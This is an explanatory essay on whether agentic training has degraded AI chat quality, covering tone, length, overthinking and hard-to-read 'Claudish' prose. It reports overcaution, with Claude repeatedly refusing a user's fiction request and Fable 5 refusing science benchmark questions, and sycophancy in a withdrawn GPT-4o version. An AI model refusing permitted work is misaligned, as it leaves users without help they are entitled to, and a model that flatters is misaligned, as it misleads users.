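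*OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that early testers said the models got stuck in unproductive loops, abandoned tasks too soon and wrote summaries that were needlessly hard to understand. Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI replied that the company had changed the models substantially in the last three or four days before launch, so some reviewers had probably judged an earlier version. Sottiaux agreed, however, that creative taste and ease of use needed improvement.

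Two apologies ten months apart suggest that OpenAI routinely puts capability first and leaves pleasantness for the next release. Neglect is less convincing as a complete explanation, because OpenAI worked on tone and writing between the two apologies. A side effect of training that returned with each new model could also produce this pattern. But GPT-6.2 Astra's loops and abandoned assignments are failures at autonomous work, so it is a poor example of a model that traded chat quality for agentic skill.

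### The replacement of GPT-4o

The loudest protest over chat came earlier and had less to do with agents. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o, the model that most people knew as ChatGPT, from the menu. Users complained that GPT-5 was cold and curt, and some wrote about GPT-4o as a lost friend. Within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers, and soon made GPT-5 warmer. Roytburg (2025) reported Altman's verdict on the launch in *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch*.

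OpenAI had changed several things at once. Users lost both the old model and the ability to choose between models, and GPT-5 came with software that decided for each prompt whether to answer quickly or think first. The day after launch, Altman wrote on X that this software had failed for part of launch day, making GPT-5 seem far less capable than it was. Some of the harshest first impressions therefore came from people who used GPT-5 while the software was failing.

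GPT-4o also tended to flatter users, and OpenAI withdrew one version of it in April 2025 for agreeing with them too readily. In Mowshowitz's collection of reactions to GPT-5.2, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage informally ranks models by how well they avoid sycophancy. He puts GPT-5.2 in the best group, GPT-5 in the second, later versions of GPT-4o in the third and the April version in the last. Users who enjoyed GPT-4o's encouragement lost something they valued, but OpenAI had reasons unrelated to coding agents for reducing flattery.

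OpenAI has since adjusted the tone repeatedly. GPT-5.1 Instant was warmer, GPT-5.2 Instant was meant to build on that warmth, and GPT-5.3 Instant, released less than four months after GPT-5.1, cut back on what OpenAI now called an overbearing tone. OpenAI can move the tone this far in either direction between minor releases, so it isn't stuck with whatever tone its agentic training produces, although it may need several attempts to find one that people like.

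### What reviewers made of the 2026 Claude models

People had recommended Anthropic's models for conversation, so complaints about them in 2026 deserve some attention. The bluntest was *The Insufferable Voice of Claude*, published in August by Confluence, a newsletter by communication consultants. The writers had loved talking to Claude 3 in 2024, but they now found Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 pedantic and predictable, and some used other models to get a break. They asked Claude to list its mannerisms, which include calling every important assumption "load-bearing", denying one claim to assert another, and ending each paragraph with a quotable line.

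One of their guesses about the cause is that people who compared replies during training chose this style. Another is that large models reason in a private shorthand and then translate it into English as if into a second language. The first guess fits the mannerisms better, because a punchy last line may please someone judging a single reply, and it becomes tiresome only for someone who reads fifty a day. The newsletter also notes that OpenAI's recent models lack this distinctive voice, which they should have if long agentic training alone produced it.

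Andrew Grush, a technology journalist who also writes fiction, had a different complaint. In *I used to love Claude*, Grush (2026) describes asking Sonnet 5 to help with a story in which aliens deliver documents that cast doubt on religious history. Claude kept refusing even after he explained that it was fiction. When he entered the same prompts in a new conversation, Claude wrote the scenario without comment. Model outputs are partly random, so a single conversation, good or bad, is weak evidence about a release.

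Grush suspects that Anthropic tightened its safety rules after the US government called Fable 5 a security risk, which would be a cause unrelated to agentic training. Of the 168 Grush readers who voted in a poll on the page, 36% said Claude had become too preachy and pushed back too hard, while 39% had noticed no problem.

Neither review argues for abandoning Claude. Grush still thought it was the best chatbot for following long, detailed threads, and Confluence's firm still provides it to all staff. Confluence's writers admire the new models' intelligence and get the prose they want by supplying a style guide and sample documents, though they resent the effort.

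The critics don't agree about which models got worse. Grush met the most resistance from Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 and Sonnet 4.6, and the least from Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Mun logadan, the blogger who blamed benchmarks for Opus 5's habit of guessing, had liked working with Opus 4.8 and admired Fable, which Confluence finds insufferable. Their complaints also differ. Grush dislikes being lectured, Mun logadan dislikes presumption and Confluence dislikes the prose. If a single decline in chat quality had accompanied the rise in agentic skill, the critics should agree more than they do.

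### The same models on chat and agent rankings

Arena, a public site for comparing models, avoids some of the problems with reviews. A visitor enters a prompt, two unnamed models reply, and the visitor votes for the better reply. The votes become scores on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. If two models score *a* and *b*, the first should win this share of the votes between them:

1 / (1 + 10^((*b* − *a*)/400))

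A lead of 10 points means winning 51% of the time, and a lead of 100 points means 64%.

Arena keeps separate boards for general chat, front-end development (building the visible part of websites) and agents. The agent board uses a percentage called net improvement instead of an Elo score. The Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026) published the standings for 16 to 22 November in *AI大模型周榜*.

| Model | Chat | Front-end development | Agents |
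|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Neon | 3rd (1513) | 6th (1765) | 3rd (18.3%) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5th (1506) | 2nd (1819) | 2nd (19.1%) |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 7th (1503) | 1st (1824) | 1st (27.4%) |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | not in top ten | 5th (1766) | 7th (13.9%) |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 29th (1482) | 17th (1683) | 24th (3.9%) |

The top three agents rank in exactly the reverse order in chat, but their chat scores are too close for this to be strong evidence of a trade-off. Gemini 4 Neon's ten-point lead over Fable 5.2 in chat amounts to winning 51 votes in 100, and each score is uncertain by nine points either way. By contrast, Fable 5.2's lead on the agent board is about nine percentage points, three times the stated uncertainty of its own score. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, is well behind the leading agents on every board. Effort settings also differ a little between boards. Opus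 5.5, for instance, ran at high effort in chat and at maximum on the other two.

OpenAI's models fit the idea of a trade-off better. None of them was in the chat top ten. GPT-6.2 Astra's absence may mean nothing, because it came out that same week and Arena lists a model only after it has collected enough votes. But GPT-6 Astra had been out since September and ranked seventh in front-end development. Google took the top three places in chat while also doing well with agents, so whatever holds OpenAI back in chat doesn't apply to all developers of strong agents.

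Successive releases from one company make a fairer test, and the closest example is Anthropic's Fable series. In that week's chat ranking, Fable 5 scored 1504, while Fable 5.1, Fable 5.2 and the older Opus 4.6 each scored 1503. Yet Fable 5.2 had more than doubled Fable 5.1's score on the Remote Labor Index, the benchmark of freelance projects. Anthropic's progress on long tasks since Opus 4.6 has brought almost no gain and no loss in Arena voters' preference for its chat models.

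Claude Opus 4.8 scored lower in chat than its predecessor, Opus 4.7. It appeared in late May 2026, and Anthropic promoted it for agentic coding and multi-step reasoning, according to IT之家. In late November it scored 1482 and ranked 30th, while Opus 4.7 had 1501. Two weeks earlier it had the same score but ranked 27th, and IT之家 singled it out as the Anthropic model that had slipped the most. A trade-off would produce this pattern, but a 19-point gap means that voters would choose the older model only about 53 times in 100. Grush also found Opus 4.8 among the most preachy models, so needless refusals could explain the deficit as well as agentic training could. The drop didn't last, as Opus 5.5, a later and stronger agent, scored 1506.

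The evidence on Opus 5 is less clear. IT之家 reported that in the week to 2 August, Opus 5 led the front-end board with 1705 points but was not in the top five for chat. Fable 5 and versions of Opus 4.6 and 4.7 took the first four chat places, and a model from Alibaba took the fifth. This is consistent with Mun logadan's preference for older Opus models, but Opus 5 was new and may have been missing from the chat board because too few people had voted on it.

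MUFG's *ArenaAI global ranking of top 40 AI language models* (2026), a summary by the Japanese bank, places the chat version of GPT-5.2 eighth on 8 April 2026. The newer GPT-5.4 was sixth at high effort and 16th when listed without an effort level. The chat version thus outranked a newer general model, unless the newer model had extra time to think. This is surprising because OpenAI had just called the tone of the same line of models cringe-inducing. OpenAI may have updated the chat version since December, as the label "latest" in its name allows. Voters who see one exchange at a time may also miss habits that irritate daily users.

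Creative writing scores can't be compared directly with the November results, because the EQ-Bench scores that EVY lists are from April and cover an earlier generation of models. Opus 4.7 appears in both sets. It led the writing test in April and still ranked tenth in chat in November, only two points behind Fable 5.2. This thin evidence suggests that Opus 4.7 still appeals to voters and that newer models with more agentic training haven't clearly passed it.

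### What else changes between releases

Some differences between releases, most dramatically those caused by safety filters, have nothing to do with how well a model writes. Claude Fable 5 declined to answer some science questions. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Vals AI first ran its benchmarks with a fallback that passed each refused question to Opus 4.8. Fable 5 then scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and came second. When refusals counted as failures, it scored 55.56% and came 94th, although the model's knowledge was the same. Someone chatting about biology may sometimes be judging Opus 4.8 without realising it if the fallback is on, or may conclude that Fable 5 is useless for the subject if it is off.

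Users can also mistake the effects of a system prompt for the model's own character. Wyatt Walls published GPT-5.2's system prompt from ChatGPT, and several readers in Mowshowitz's collection blamed it for some of the model's stiffness. The user who found GPT-5.2 a chore to deal with and too eager to sound clever had tried it only in the app. Asking the same questions without OpenAI's system prompt would have shown how much of that behavior came from the model. Technical faults cause similar confusion, as with GPT-5's broken switch or the faults that affected Claude Code in spring 2026.

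The people complaining are also self-selected. Mowshowitz asked followers for reactions, and Grush's poll appeared below an article about Claude getting worse. These sources show what kinds of annoyance exist, but give almost no evidence of how common those annoyances are or whether they have become more common since the previous release.

Rising general capability can cause the opposite error by hiding a real decline in chat quality. Arena describes its main text board as covering maths, coding, creative writing and other open-ended requests. If half the votes depend on accuracy and half on prose, a new model that beats its predecessor 58% of the time on accuracy and 42% of the time on prose wins half the votes overall and gets the same score. The flat score from Fable 5 to Fable 5.2 could reflect gains in accuracy offset by losses in prose.

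GPT-5.2 may have become more accurate while its writing got worse. OpenAI, using other models to check the answers, found errors in 6.1% of GPT-5.2's ChatGPT answers when it had web search, compared with 8.8% for GPT-5.1. Without search, the rate fell only slightly, from 12.7% to 12.0%. Voters who cared about facts therefore had some reason to prefer GPT-5.2 in the same months that people who cared about prose were asking for GPT-4.5. A single overall score can't show both changes, so a decline in writing would show up only where people rate the writing separately.

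## Do models built for autonomous work give longer and slower answers?

People who complain that a model goes on too long may mean the length of its chat replies, the number of progress updates it sends during a task, the length of the files it writes, or the time it spends on hidden reasoning before it answers. One of these can increase while another decreases. If a user asks whether cooked rice can be frozen, one model might reason for ten seconds and write two sentences, while another starts at once and writes a page. Training could make a model slower without making it wordier, or the reverse.

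### What developers tell their customers

The most useful public record of these changes is the prompting guides that developers publish for customers who build products on their models. Those customers have to adjust their instructions if a new model writes more than the old one, so developers have a reason to admit awkward changes that a launch announcement would leave out.

The Claude entries in the table below come from Anthropic's 2025 guide to the Claude 4 models and four newer guides: *Prompting Claude Opus 4.8*, *Prompting Claude Opus 5*, *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* and *Prompting best practices*. The GPT entries come from OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.5* and *Using GPT-6.2*. For Claude, the last column shows the default behavior described in Anthropic's *Thinking*. A dash means the guide describes no general tendency.

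| Model | Chat replies | Updates and files in long tasks | Hidden thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Less verbose than earlier models | May skip summaries after tool calls | Off |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Usually shorter on simple lookups, much longer on open-ended analysis | More regular updates | Off |
| Claude Opus 5 | Longer than earlier Opus models | More narration, and often longer files | On |
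| Claude Fable 5.1 | Less formatting, sometimes longer sentences | Fewer updates than Fable 5 | Always on |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | – | Sometimes few updates | Always on |
| GPT-5.5 | More concise and direct | – | Medium effort |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | More concise and direct than earlier models | – | Medium effort recommended |

Emphasizing autonomous work evidently has no single effect on the length of answers. Anthropic describes Opus 5 as built for complex agentic coding and enterprise work, and OpenAI recommends GPT-5.5 for coding and tool-heavy agents, but Opus 5's replies became longer while GPT-5.5's became more concise. Length has also varied among the models Anthropic promoted for long autonomous work. Opus 4.8 matched the length of its replies to the question, Opus 5 wrote more than its predecessors, and Fable 5.1 wrote little during long tasks.

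These guides are only rough evidence, because they describe whether answers got longer or shorter but not by how much. Each compares a model with the same company's earlier ones, so a "concise" GPT model could still write more than a "long" Claude model. They also describe the models as programmers use them, without the system prompt that a chat app adds. Some of the descriptions are also old. The claim that Claude has become "less verbose" was about Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Anthropic now uses nearly the same words for its latest models as a group, but lists Opus 5, Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 among the exceptions.

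Independent counts of reply length across releases would be better evidence. They would need to use the same prompts, effort setting and system prompt for every model, and to count words instead of tokens, for two reasons. First, the usual token total includes hidden thinking. In a sample usage record from Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, a request produced 348 output tokens, of which 312 were thinking, leaving only about 36 for the visible reply. Second, Anthropic changed how its models divide text into tokens. According to its notes on Fable 5.1, the same text produces roughly 30% more tokens on Opus 4.7 and later models than on earlier ones.

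### Too much narration, or minutes of silence

Models have given both too few and too many progress updates. Opus 5 tends to announce what it is about to do, and its messages during agentic work are often longer than those of earlier models. Anthropic suggests telling it to write one sentence before the first tool call and then report only important findings or changes of direction. The model also tends to narrate corrections to its earlier statements, which can clutter an ordinary conversation. Anthropic recommends having it mention only errors that would change the user's code, conclusions or decisions.

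Fable 5.1 has the opposite problem. Users can go minutes without an update, or receive a final report that covers only the last step. Anthropic finds that this gets worse at higher effort and in longer chains of tool calls. Part of the silence can come from the software around the model. Fable 5.1 returns its short notes between tool calls in the same channel as its hidden thinking, and by default that channel reaches the developer empty, so a customer may see nothing even when the model wrote regular updates. Some customers also still use system prompts written for chattier models that tell the model to save all findings for the end. Anthropic advises removing those instructions before asking for more updates.

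Both habits matter mostly in chats where the model uses tools before answering, such as searching the web or reading several files, because the user is waiting and can't tell whether anything is happening. OpenAI recommends a short opening message in these cases, which makes GPT-5.5 feel more responsive without making it faster.

Opus 5 often writes longer reports, summaries and other documents to disk than earlier models did. A customer who shortens the model's chat replies may still receive a bloated report, and Anthropic supplies a separate instruction against filler sections and redundant summaries in files. When building an open-ended feature, Fable 5.1 may also save more test files than the change needs. Anthropic reports that an instruction against these extra files substantially reduced them with no measurable loss in task success, which suggests that many of them did not help.

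### What the effort setting changes

Someone who finds Opus 5 too wordy might reasonably try a lower effort setting. Anthropic's *Effort* explains in general terms that the setting affects every token the model produces, including explanations, tool calls and thinking. Lower effort usually means fewer tool calls, less preamble and shorter confirmations.

The advice for individual models is different. On Opus 5, effort controls how much the model thinks, and lowering it does not reliably shorten the visible reply. On Fable 5.2, effort barely changes reply length. Opus 4.8 follows the setting more closely in the scope of its work, since at low and medium effort it does only what the user asked for.

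Suppose Opus 5 writes 2,000 tokens of thinking and a 500-token reply at high effort. At low effort, the thinking might fall to 400 tokens while the reply stays at 500. Total output would drop by 64%, from 2,500 tokens to 900, so the answer would arrive sooner and cost less, but the user would have just as much to read.

This is possible because effort is what Anthropic calls a behavioural signal, not a word limit, so its effect depends on how the model has learned to respond. Opus 5 may have learned to cut back mainly on thinking, although Anthropic does not explain the cause. A developer can also set a hard limit on total output, but that limit covers thinking and reply together, so a low one can cut off the answer partway through after a long stretch of thinking.

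Plain instructions work better. Anthropic reports that a short request for focused, concise replies works on Opus 5, and recommends repeating it near the end of a long system prompt. OpenAI gives developers one control for reasoning effort and another for answer length, and advises them to treat the length of the final answer as separate from the quality of the reasoning. Both companies' advice implies that wordiness is a default that customers can easily change. If agentic training causes it at all, it is a less serious drawback than a lost ability would be. But most people who use a chat app never write a system prompt, so they get whatever length the company chose.

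### Waiting for an answer to a simple question

Hidden thinking has changed more consistently than reply length. On Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8, thinking is off unless a developer turns it on. On Opus 5 it is on by default, and developers can turn it off only at high effort or below. On Opus 5.5 and all the Fable models, it is always on. Claude app users have less choice than developers. Anthropic's *Change the model, effort, and thinking settings* lists six models on which they cannot turn thinking off, including Opus 5 and the small, fast Haiku 5.5.

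Anthropic calls always-on thinking adaptive because the model decides for each request whether to think and how much. It might answer a simple factual question without thinking, but it would think at length about a tricky bug. Opus 5.5 runs at medium effort by default, where it may skip thinking for simple queries, so always-on thinking may add no delay when it answers the question about frozen rice.

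Fable 5.2 is the exception, because it thinks before almost every reply at high effort and above, and high is the default for developers. In Anthropic's tests, telling it to answer directly without deliberating did not stop it from thinking at medium effort and above. Lowering the effort setting works reliably, but users have to know about the setting and remember to raise it again for harder questions.

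The delay depends on how much the model thinks. If a model produced 80 tokens a second, 400 tokens of thinking would add five seconds before the first word, and an 80-token reply would then take one second. Developers can hide the thinking, so the reply appears slightly sooner because the server doesn't have to send the thinking text first. But the model still has to produce that text, and Anthropic still charges for it.

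Anthropic tells Claude app users that simple questions, basic information requests and general writing don't need extra effort or thinking. For developers who build chat products, it recommends medium or low effort on Sonnet 5.5, which defaults to high, and low effort on Haiku 5.5. So no single setting is best for both long coding tasks and small talk. A model that judged difficulty perfectly wouldn't need different settings, and adaptive thinking is an attempt to have the model make that judgment.

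Conversation can also make a model think more. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 tends to use more tokens in interactive coding sessions than in autonomous ones, mainly because it reasons more after each user message. Anthropic considers the extra reasoning partly useful because it can improve coherence and coding over a long session. But it advises companies that want to save tokens to describe the whole task at the start and require fewer human interactions, which is the opposite of how people chat.

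Anthropic warns in *Prompting Claude Fable 5* that a single request on a hard task can take the model many minutes at higher effort, and that autonomous runs can last for hours. It calls this one of the largest shifts for teams adopting the model. At higher effort, Fable 5 can also gather more context and deliberate longer than routine work needs. Agentic models don't have to be slower, though. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 needs fewer reasoning tokens than earlier models to reach strong results, even at the same effort setting.

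### Experiments on overthinking

Reasoning models can waste many tokens on easy questions. In *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024) studied early models that had learned to reason at length, such as Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview. To add 2 and 3, such a model could use about twenty times as many tokens as a conventional one. Much of the excess came from solving the same problem again. On the maths problems they tested, when a model got the right answer, its first solution was already correct more than 92% of the time, so later attempts rarely improved accuracy.

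*OptimalThinkingBench* (Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model can avoid this waste without becoming careless on hard problems. Half of the benchmark is simple questions from 72 domains, and the other half is difficult reasoning tasks. On the simple half, a correct answer earns less credit the more the model thought. The score is an average over many limits on thinking, and at each limit an answer counts only if it is correct and the thinking stayed within the limit. If the limits run from 0 to 1,000 tokens, a correct answer scores about 0.7 after 300 tokens of thinking and 1 after none.

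None of the 33 models that Aggarwal and colleagues tested did well at balancing efficiency on simple questions with accuracy on hard ones. Models that think often spent hundreds of tokens on the simplest questions without becoming more accurate. Large models that didn't think often did worse on the hard tasks than much smaller models that did. Turning thinking off would therefore make a chatbot faster on most simple questions but worse on the occasional hard one.

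Both studies predate the current models, and they compare models that reason with models that don't, so neither isolates the effect of agentic training. They also measure hidden reasoning, so they support the complaint that answers are slow but don't address whether they are too long.

Developers' advice suggests that newer models still overthink in some conditions. OpenAI warns that higher effort on GPT-5.5 can cause overthinking, unnecessary searches and worse output if the instructions conflict, the tools are open-ended or the model has no clear rule for when to stop. A chat in which someone thinks aloud with web search on can easily meet all three conditions. Anthropic warns that Opus 4.8 sometimes overthinks at its maximum setting.

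### Raters also reward length

Preference training could make replies longer even if a model had never done agentic work, because a model trained on raters' choices also learns any preference they have for longer replies.

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues showed in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) how strongly an automated judge can favor longer answers. In the AlpacaEval benchmark, GPT-4 compares a model's replies with those of a fixed baseline model. A model compared with itself should win half the time. When the researchers told the baseline model to be concise, it won only 22.9% of the time against its own normal replies, and when they told it to be verbose, it won 64.3%. A statistical correction for length narrowed the range to between 41.9% and 51.6%. The model's knowledge was the same throughout, so most of the original gap came from the judge's preference for length.

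The judge in that experiment was a language model, but people share the preference. In *Does Style Matter?*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang (2024) analysed visitors' votes on Arena. Length influenced votes more than the other style features they examined, such as headings, lists and bold text. Once they adjusted for style, GPT-4o mini fell in the rankings and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose.

Raters' preferences affect users only if training passes them on to the model. Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *A Long Way to Go*, using three sets of preference data. Most of the improvement in reward during training came from longer replies. A reward based only on length reproduced most of the gains that ordinary preference training had achieved over supervised fine-tuning. The models were small by today's standards, and current models may have been corrected for this problem, since developers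 have known about it for years. The experiments show that preference training can lengthen replies, but nobody has shown this as directly for agentic training.

The two explanations predict extra text in different places. Raters usually see the reply but not the hidden reasoning, so preference training should lengthen replies, including those to easy questions. Outcome-based training should mainly add thinking and extra steps. Opus 5's long replies therefore look more like a product of preference training, especially since they stay long when the model thinks less. The cause of its narration and long files is less clear. Announcing each step might help a model keep track of a long task, but a long report might also impress a grader.

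Anthropic could probably settle the question by saving copies of the model before and after each stage of training, giving them the same everyday questions without tools, and counting the words in their replies. If length jumped after preference training and stayed flat through agentic training, raters' preferences would be the likely cause. The order of the stages could affect the result, so a cleaner experiment would train three versions of the same starting model, one on preferences, one on agentic tasks and one on both.

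An easier test for outsiders is to collect Opus 5's normal replies and its replies under Anthropic's conciseness instruction, then ask people to choose between them without knowing which is which. If people prefer the long replies, preference training remains a plausible source of the extra length. If they prefer the short ones, preference training becomes a less likely source, unless Anthropic's raters had different tastes from users or judged the replies more hastily.

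## Why do some agentic models write prose that is hard to read?

A short reply can take longer to understand than a long one if it is packed with jargon. In 2026, users of coding agents complained about this so often that the style acquired a nickname, Claudish, after Anthropic's Claude, although other companies' agents write it too. In an interview for the University of Waterloo's *Q and A with the Experts*, the computer scientist Yuntian Deng describes the style as very concise statements about complicated relationships, written in compact technical vocabulary. Typical expressions include "load-bearing" and "gated on". *Compile by Training* (Deng, Nie and Shieber, 2026) adds explicit contrasts and hyphenated compounds ending in "-shaped" or "-gated".

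Suppose an agent has just fixed the shop software that added tax twice to refunds. This invented final report is in Claudish:

> Double-tax was seam-shaped: the refund helper now defers to the gate, so tax has one owner. Receipts were leaning on the old seam (the two reds) → repointed. Suite green; sales lane byte-identical.

This is a plain version, also invented:

> Refunds included tax twice because two functions each added it, so I removed that step from one of them. Two tests then failed because the emailed receipts relied on it. I changed the receipts to use the other function's figure, and all the tests now pass. Ordinary sales work as before.

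The model made up the labels "the gate" and "the old seam" while it was working, and the programmer has never seen them. The programmer also hasn't seen the failed tests, which the model calls "the two reds". The model describes functions and receipts as doing things that people normally do, such as deferring and leaning. A reader could work out what any one of these phrases means, but has to work out several in every sentence.

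Claudish isn't always shorter than plain English. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) gives the example "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land", which means "Only owners can merge". The Claudish version is longer and makes the same point twice, so a habit of saving words can't be the whole explanation.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI acknowledge

Anthropic warns developers that Fable 5 can become hard to follow in long or agentic conversations. Symptoms include chains of arrows, deep implementation detail and references to thinking the user never saw. Anthropic's suggested instructions allow terse shorthand between tool calls, but tell the model to write the final report for someone who has seen none of the work. The report should start with the outcome, use complete sentences, avoid labels the model invented while working, and favor clarity over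 brevity when the two conflict.

OpenAI describes nearly the same problem in GPT-6.2. During longer tasks, shorthand from the model's reasoning, or from other agents working with it, can end up in the final answer. OpenAI suggests telling the model to write that answer afresh, without copying its reasoning or the style of that reasoning. It also tells the model that the user won't see the earlier progress updates, because the software collapses them when the final answer appears. The display is therefore part of the problem, since a user who could still read an earlier update would understand a reference to it.

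Two rival companies with separate training programmes have described labels from a model's working notes appearing in its reports, which suggests that the cause is how agents work rather than one company's taste. The model writes its report as a continuation of everything in its context, including its own notes. If it has called a function "the gate" forty times, it will probably use that name in the report too. Deleting the notes before the model writes the report might help, but OpenAI warns that answer quality can decline when GPT-6.2 loses access to its earlier reasoning. Neither company says in its guide how often this happens.

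Anthropic gives a different account of the next model, Fable 5.1, in *Claude Fable 5.1へのプロンプト*, the Japanese edition of its guide to the model. It says Fable 5.1 uses few stock phrases and little unexplained jargon, but its prose is sometimes denser than Fable 5's, with longer sentences and fewer paragraph breaks. Anthropic recommends an instruction against "mannered prose", meaning metaphor and flourish in place of direct statement, and says a one-line request to remove all mannered prose often works too.

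### Counting the difficult features

Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, counted features that earlier research on reading had linked to difficulty. They studied nine leading or nearly leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and two Chinese companies, along with five small open models. These examples come from the models' replies:

| Feature | Example |
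|---|---|
| Relative clause without "that" | "one of the best genres you could pick" |
| Noun used as a verb | "So yes - calendar it." |
| Inanimate subject with a verb for living things | "The whole conversation is eating its own tail." |
| Three or more nouns stacked together | "absolute dotfile backup path handling" |
| Long distance between related words | "Has the building had water, mold, structural, or insurance claims?" |
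| Rare combination of words | "Every behavioral test was verified red against the original" |

Some of these are ordinary English, so only their frequency matters. All nine of the larger models used rare word combinations and inanimate subjects of this kind more often than people did. For both features, the only human writing in the comparison was essays by American school students. The essays had earned good marks, but students may still write more simply than adults. In conversation, most of the nine models also used more stacked nouns, put related words further apart and left "that" out of relative clauses more often than people did. The human baseline for conversation was film and television subtitles, which mostly record speech.

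Clark and colleagues therefore added a comparison that didn't rely on human writers. They had software translate each sentence into Japanese and back, which roughly preserved the meaning but replaced the wording. If a feature became rarer after translation, the model had used it where more ordinary wording was available. Rare word pairs, nouns used as verbs and inanimate subjects all became rarer for nearly all of the larger models. Translation software favours common wording, so it would simplify almost any unusual text. But the replies of Meta's small Llama models barely changed, so the larger models' wording must have been less ordinary to begin with.

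In the same study, Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than its predecessor, Opus 5, in 19 of 21 comparisons of these features, and the margins of error didn't overlap in eight of those. *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human* (Franzen, 2026) reports an analysis by the marketing agency Graphite, which compared the words that models and people used in articles on 9,974 matched topics. The distance from human word choice fell from 0.064 for Opus 5 to 0.052 for Opus 5.5, but Graphite still found 2,548 words, phrases and sentence patterns that Opus 5.5 used at least twice as often as people did.

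Opus 5.5 is also the stronger agent of the two, and its prose is more ordinary, so stronger agentic skill does not have to come with dense prose. But Anthropic may have trained it specifically to write better, in which case the training for autonomous work could still have made its prose denser than it would otherwise have been.

### Dense prose in chats without tools

The models that Clark and colleagues tested wrote dense prose even in casual conversation. Each model held ten chats of up to 12 turns, without tools, on subjects such as learning the guitar at 40 or getting a first dog. Another language model played the user. Round-trip translation changed the chat replies in much the same ways as it changed replies in coding sessions, so models can write dense prose without a long series of tool calls.

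The changes were smaller in the essays, which the models wrote in a single reply. Clark and colleagues suspect that some of the density builds up over a long exchange, but the essays may also have changed less because school essays call for a plainer style than a chat or a bug report. The study didn't compare early and late replies in the same conversation.

Potash (2026), in *An Anatomy of AI Criticism*, describes an experiment in which Claude wrote a book about ways AI can improve people's lives. As the context grew, the prose became abstract and full of jargon. Technical source material can't easily explain the change, since the book wasn't about software, but a single manuscript shows only that this can happen.

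The counts cover grammar and word choice, but the leak that Anthropic and OpenAI describe also involves missing context. "I kept the second option" is plain English, but a reader who never saw the options can't tell what was kept. Dense wording appears in ordinary chat, while references to unseen work have been reported mainly after long tasks. Researchers could separate the effect of tool use from that of length by asking a model the same question after a hundred tool calls and after an equally long conversation, then comparing the answers.

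### How reasoning text drifts from ordinary English

If the shorthand leaks from a model's reasoning text, reinforcement learning may have put it there. Sullivan and Koller prove that outcome-based reinforcement learning, which ignores wording, sets no upper limit on how far a model's reasoning can drift from human language. Supervised fine-tuning does set a limit, because the model has to match fixed examples.

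The proof shows only that drift can happen. To test whether it does, Sullivan and Koller trained three small models on school maths problems, using each method five times per model. They cut the reasoning off at various points and had other small models guess the answer it was leading to without seeing the question. Reasoning counted as more legible the earlier these models guessed correctly.

Llama and Google's Gemma produced reasoning that was harder to follow after reinforcement learning than after supervised fine-tuning, even when the two versions had similar accuracy. Alibaba's Qwen showed almost no difference. It could already solve many of the problems, and about two-thirds of its improvement came from learning to stop after giving an answer. Sullivan and Koller conclude that this drift occurs when a model has to discover new ways of solving problems, as developers want their most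 advanced agents to do.

These models had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and Llama and Gemma still got most of the problems wrong after reinforcement learning, so some of what looks like drift may be muddled reasoning. In one example, a model confuses the price of a dog with the price of grooming it, which could simply be a mistake.

Sullivan and Koller also prove that limiting drift limits the reward a model can earn, and they take this as a sign that legible reasoning may reduce performance. The proof supports a weaker conclusion, because their measure of drift covers answers as well as wording. Suppose people get a question right 90% of the time. A model that gets it right 99% of the time has a drift of about 0.14, and one that gets it right 99.99% of the time has a drift of about 0.60, even if both write identical, clear prose. The earlier experiments they review are better evidence that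 legibility lowers performance. DeepSeek found that rewarding consistent language made R1's reasoning more readable but slightly less accurate, and Jose found in 2025 that removing illegible passages from models' reasoning considerably hurt their performance.

All of this concerns reasoning text, which a developer could leave strange as long as the final report was clear. One finding by Clark and colleagues connects the two. They examined the final replies of three versions of Olmo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The difficult features were more common in the version trained to follow instructions than in the base version, and more common still in the version trained to reason, which used them as often as the leading commercial models did. The reasoning version also had a different system prompt, and its training differed in more than one way, so this isn't a clean test of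 whether the style of reasoning text carries over into replies.

### Can a penalty on length make sentences denser?

Clark and colleagues propose that training for code and maths rewards models for packing information into few tokens, because context length is limited and long contexts are expensive. They tested part of this idea on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, which had to turn a structured description of an event into one English sentence. Often two versions were correct, such as "the book the professor wrote" and "the book that the professor wrote". A correct sentence earned 1 point, minus a penalty *λ* for each token. With *λ* = 0.03, a correct sentence of ten tokens earns 0.70, and adding "that" lowers the score to 0.67.

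In some runs, the researchers also penalised the model for drifting from its original behaviour, with a strength *β*. If the short version saves *Δ* tokens, the best possible policy under both penalties is

odds of the short version = original odds × e^(*λΔ*/*β*)

With *β* = 0.04 and *λ* = 0.1, saving one token multiplies the odds of the shorter version by about 12, so a model that would have chosen it 50% of the time chooses it 92% of the time. With *λ* = 0.01, the model chooses it only 56% of the time.

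In practice, too, the model left out the word "that" more often when the length penalty was higher. Without the penalty on drift, it dropped the word more than 98% of the time at every length penalty above zero, whereas people drop it in some contexts and keep it in others. With neither penalty, the rate ranged from 0% to 100% across runs.

The habit also carried over to similar phrases that weren't in the training, such as "sure the door was locked" instead of "sure that the door was locked". But only one of four unrelated constructions shifted. "The old house's roof" replaced "the roof of the old house", and only when there was no penalty on drift.

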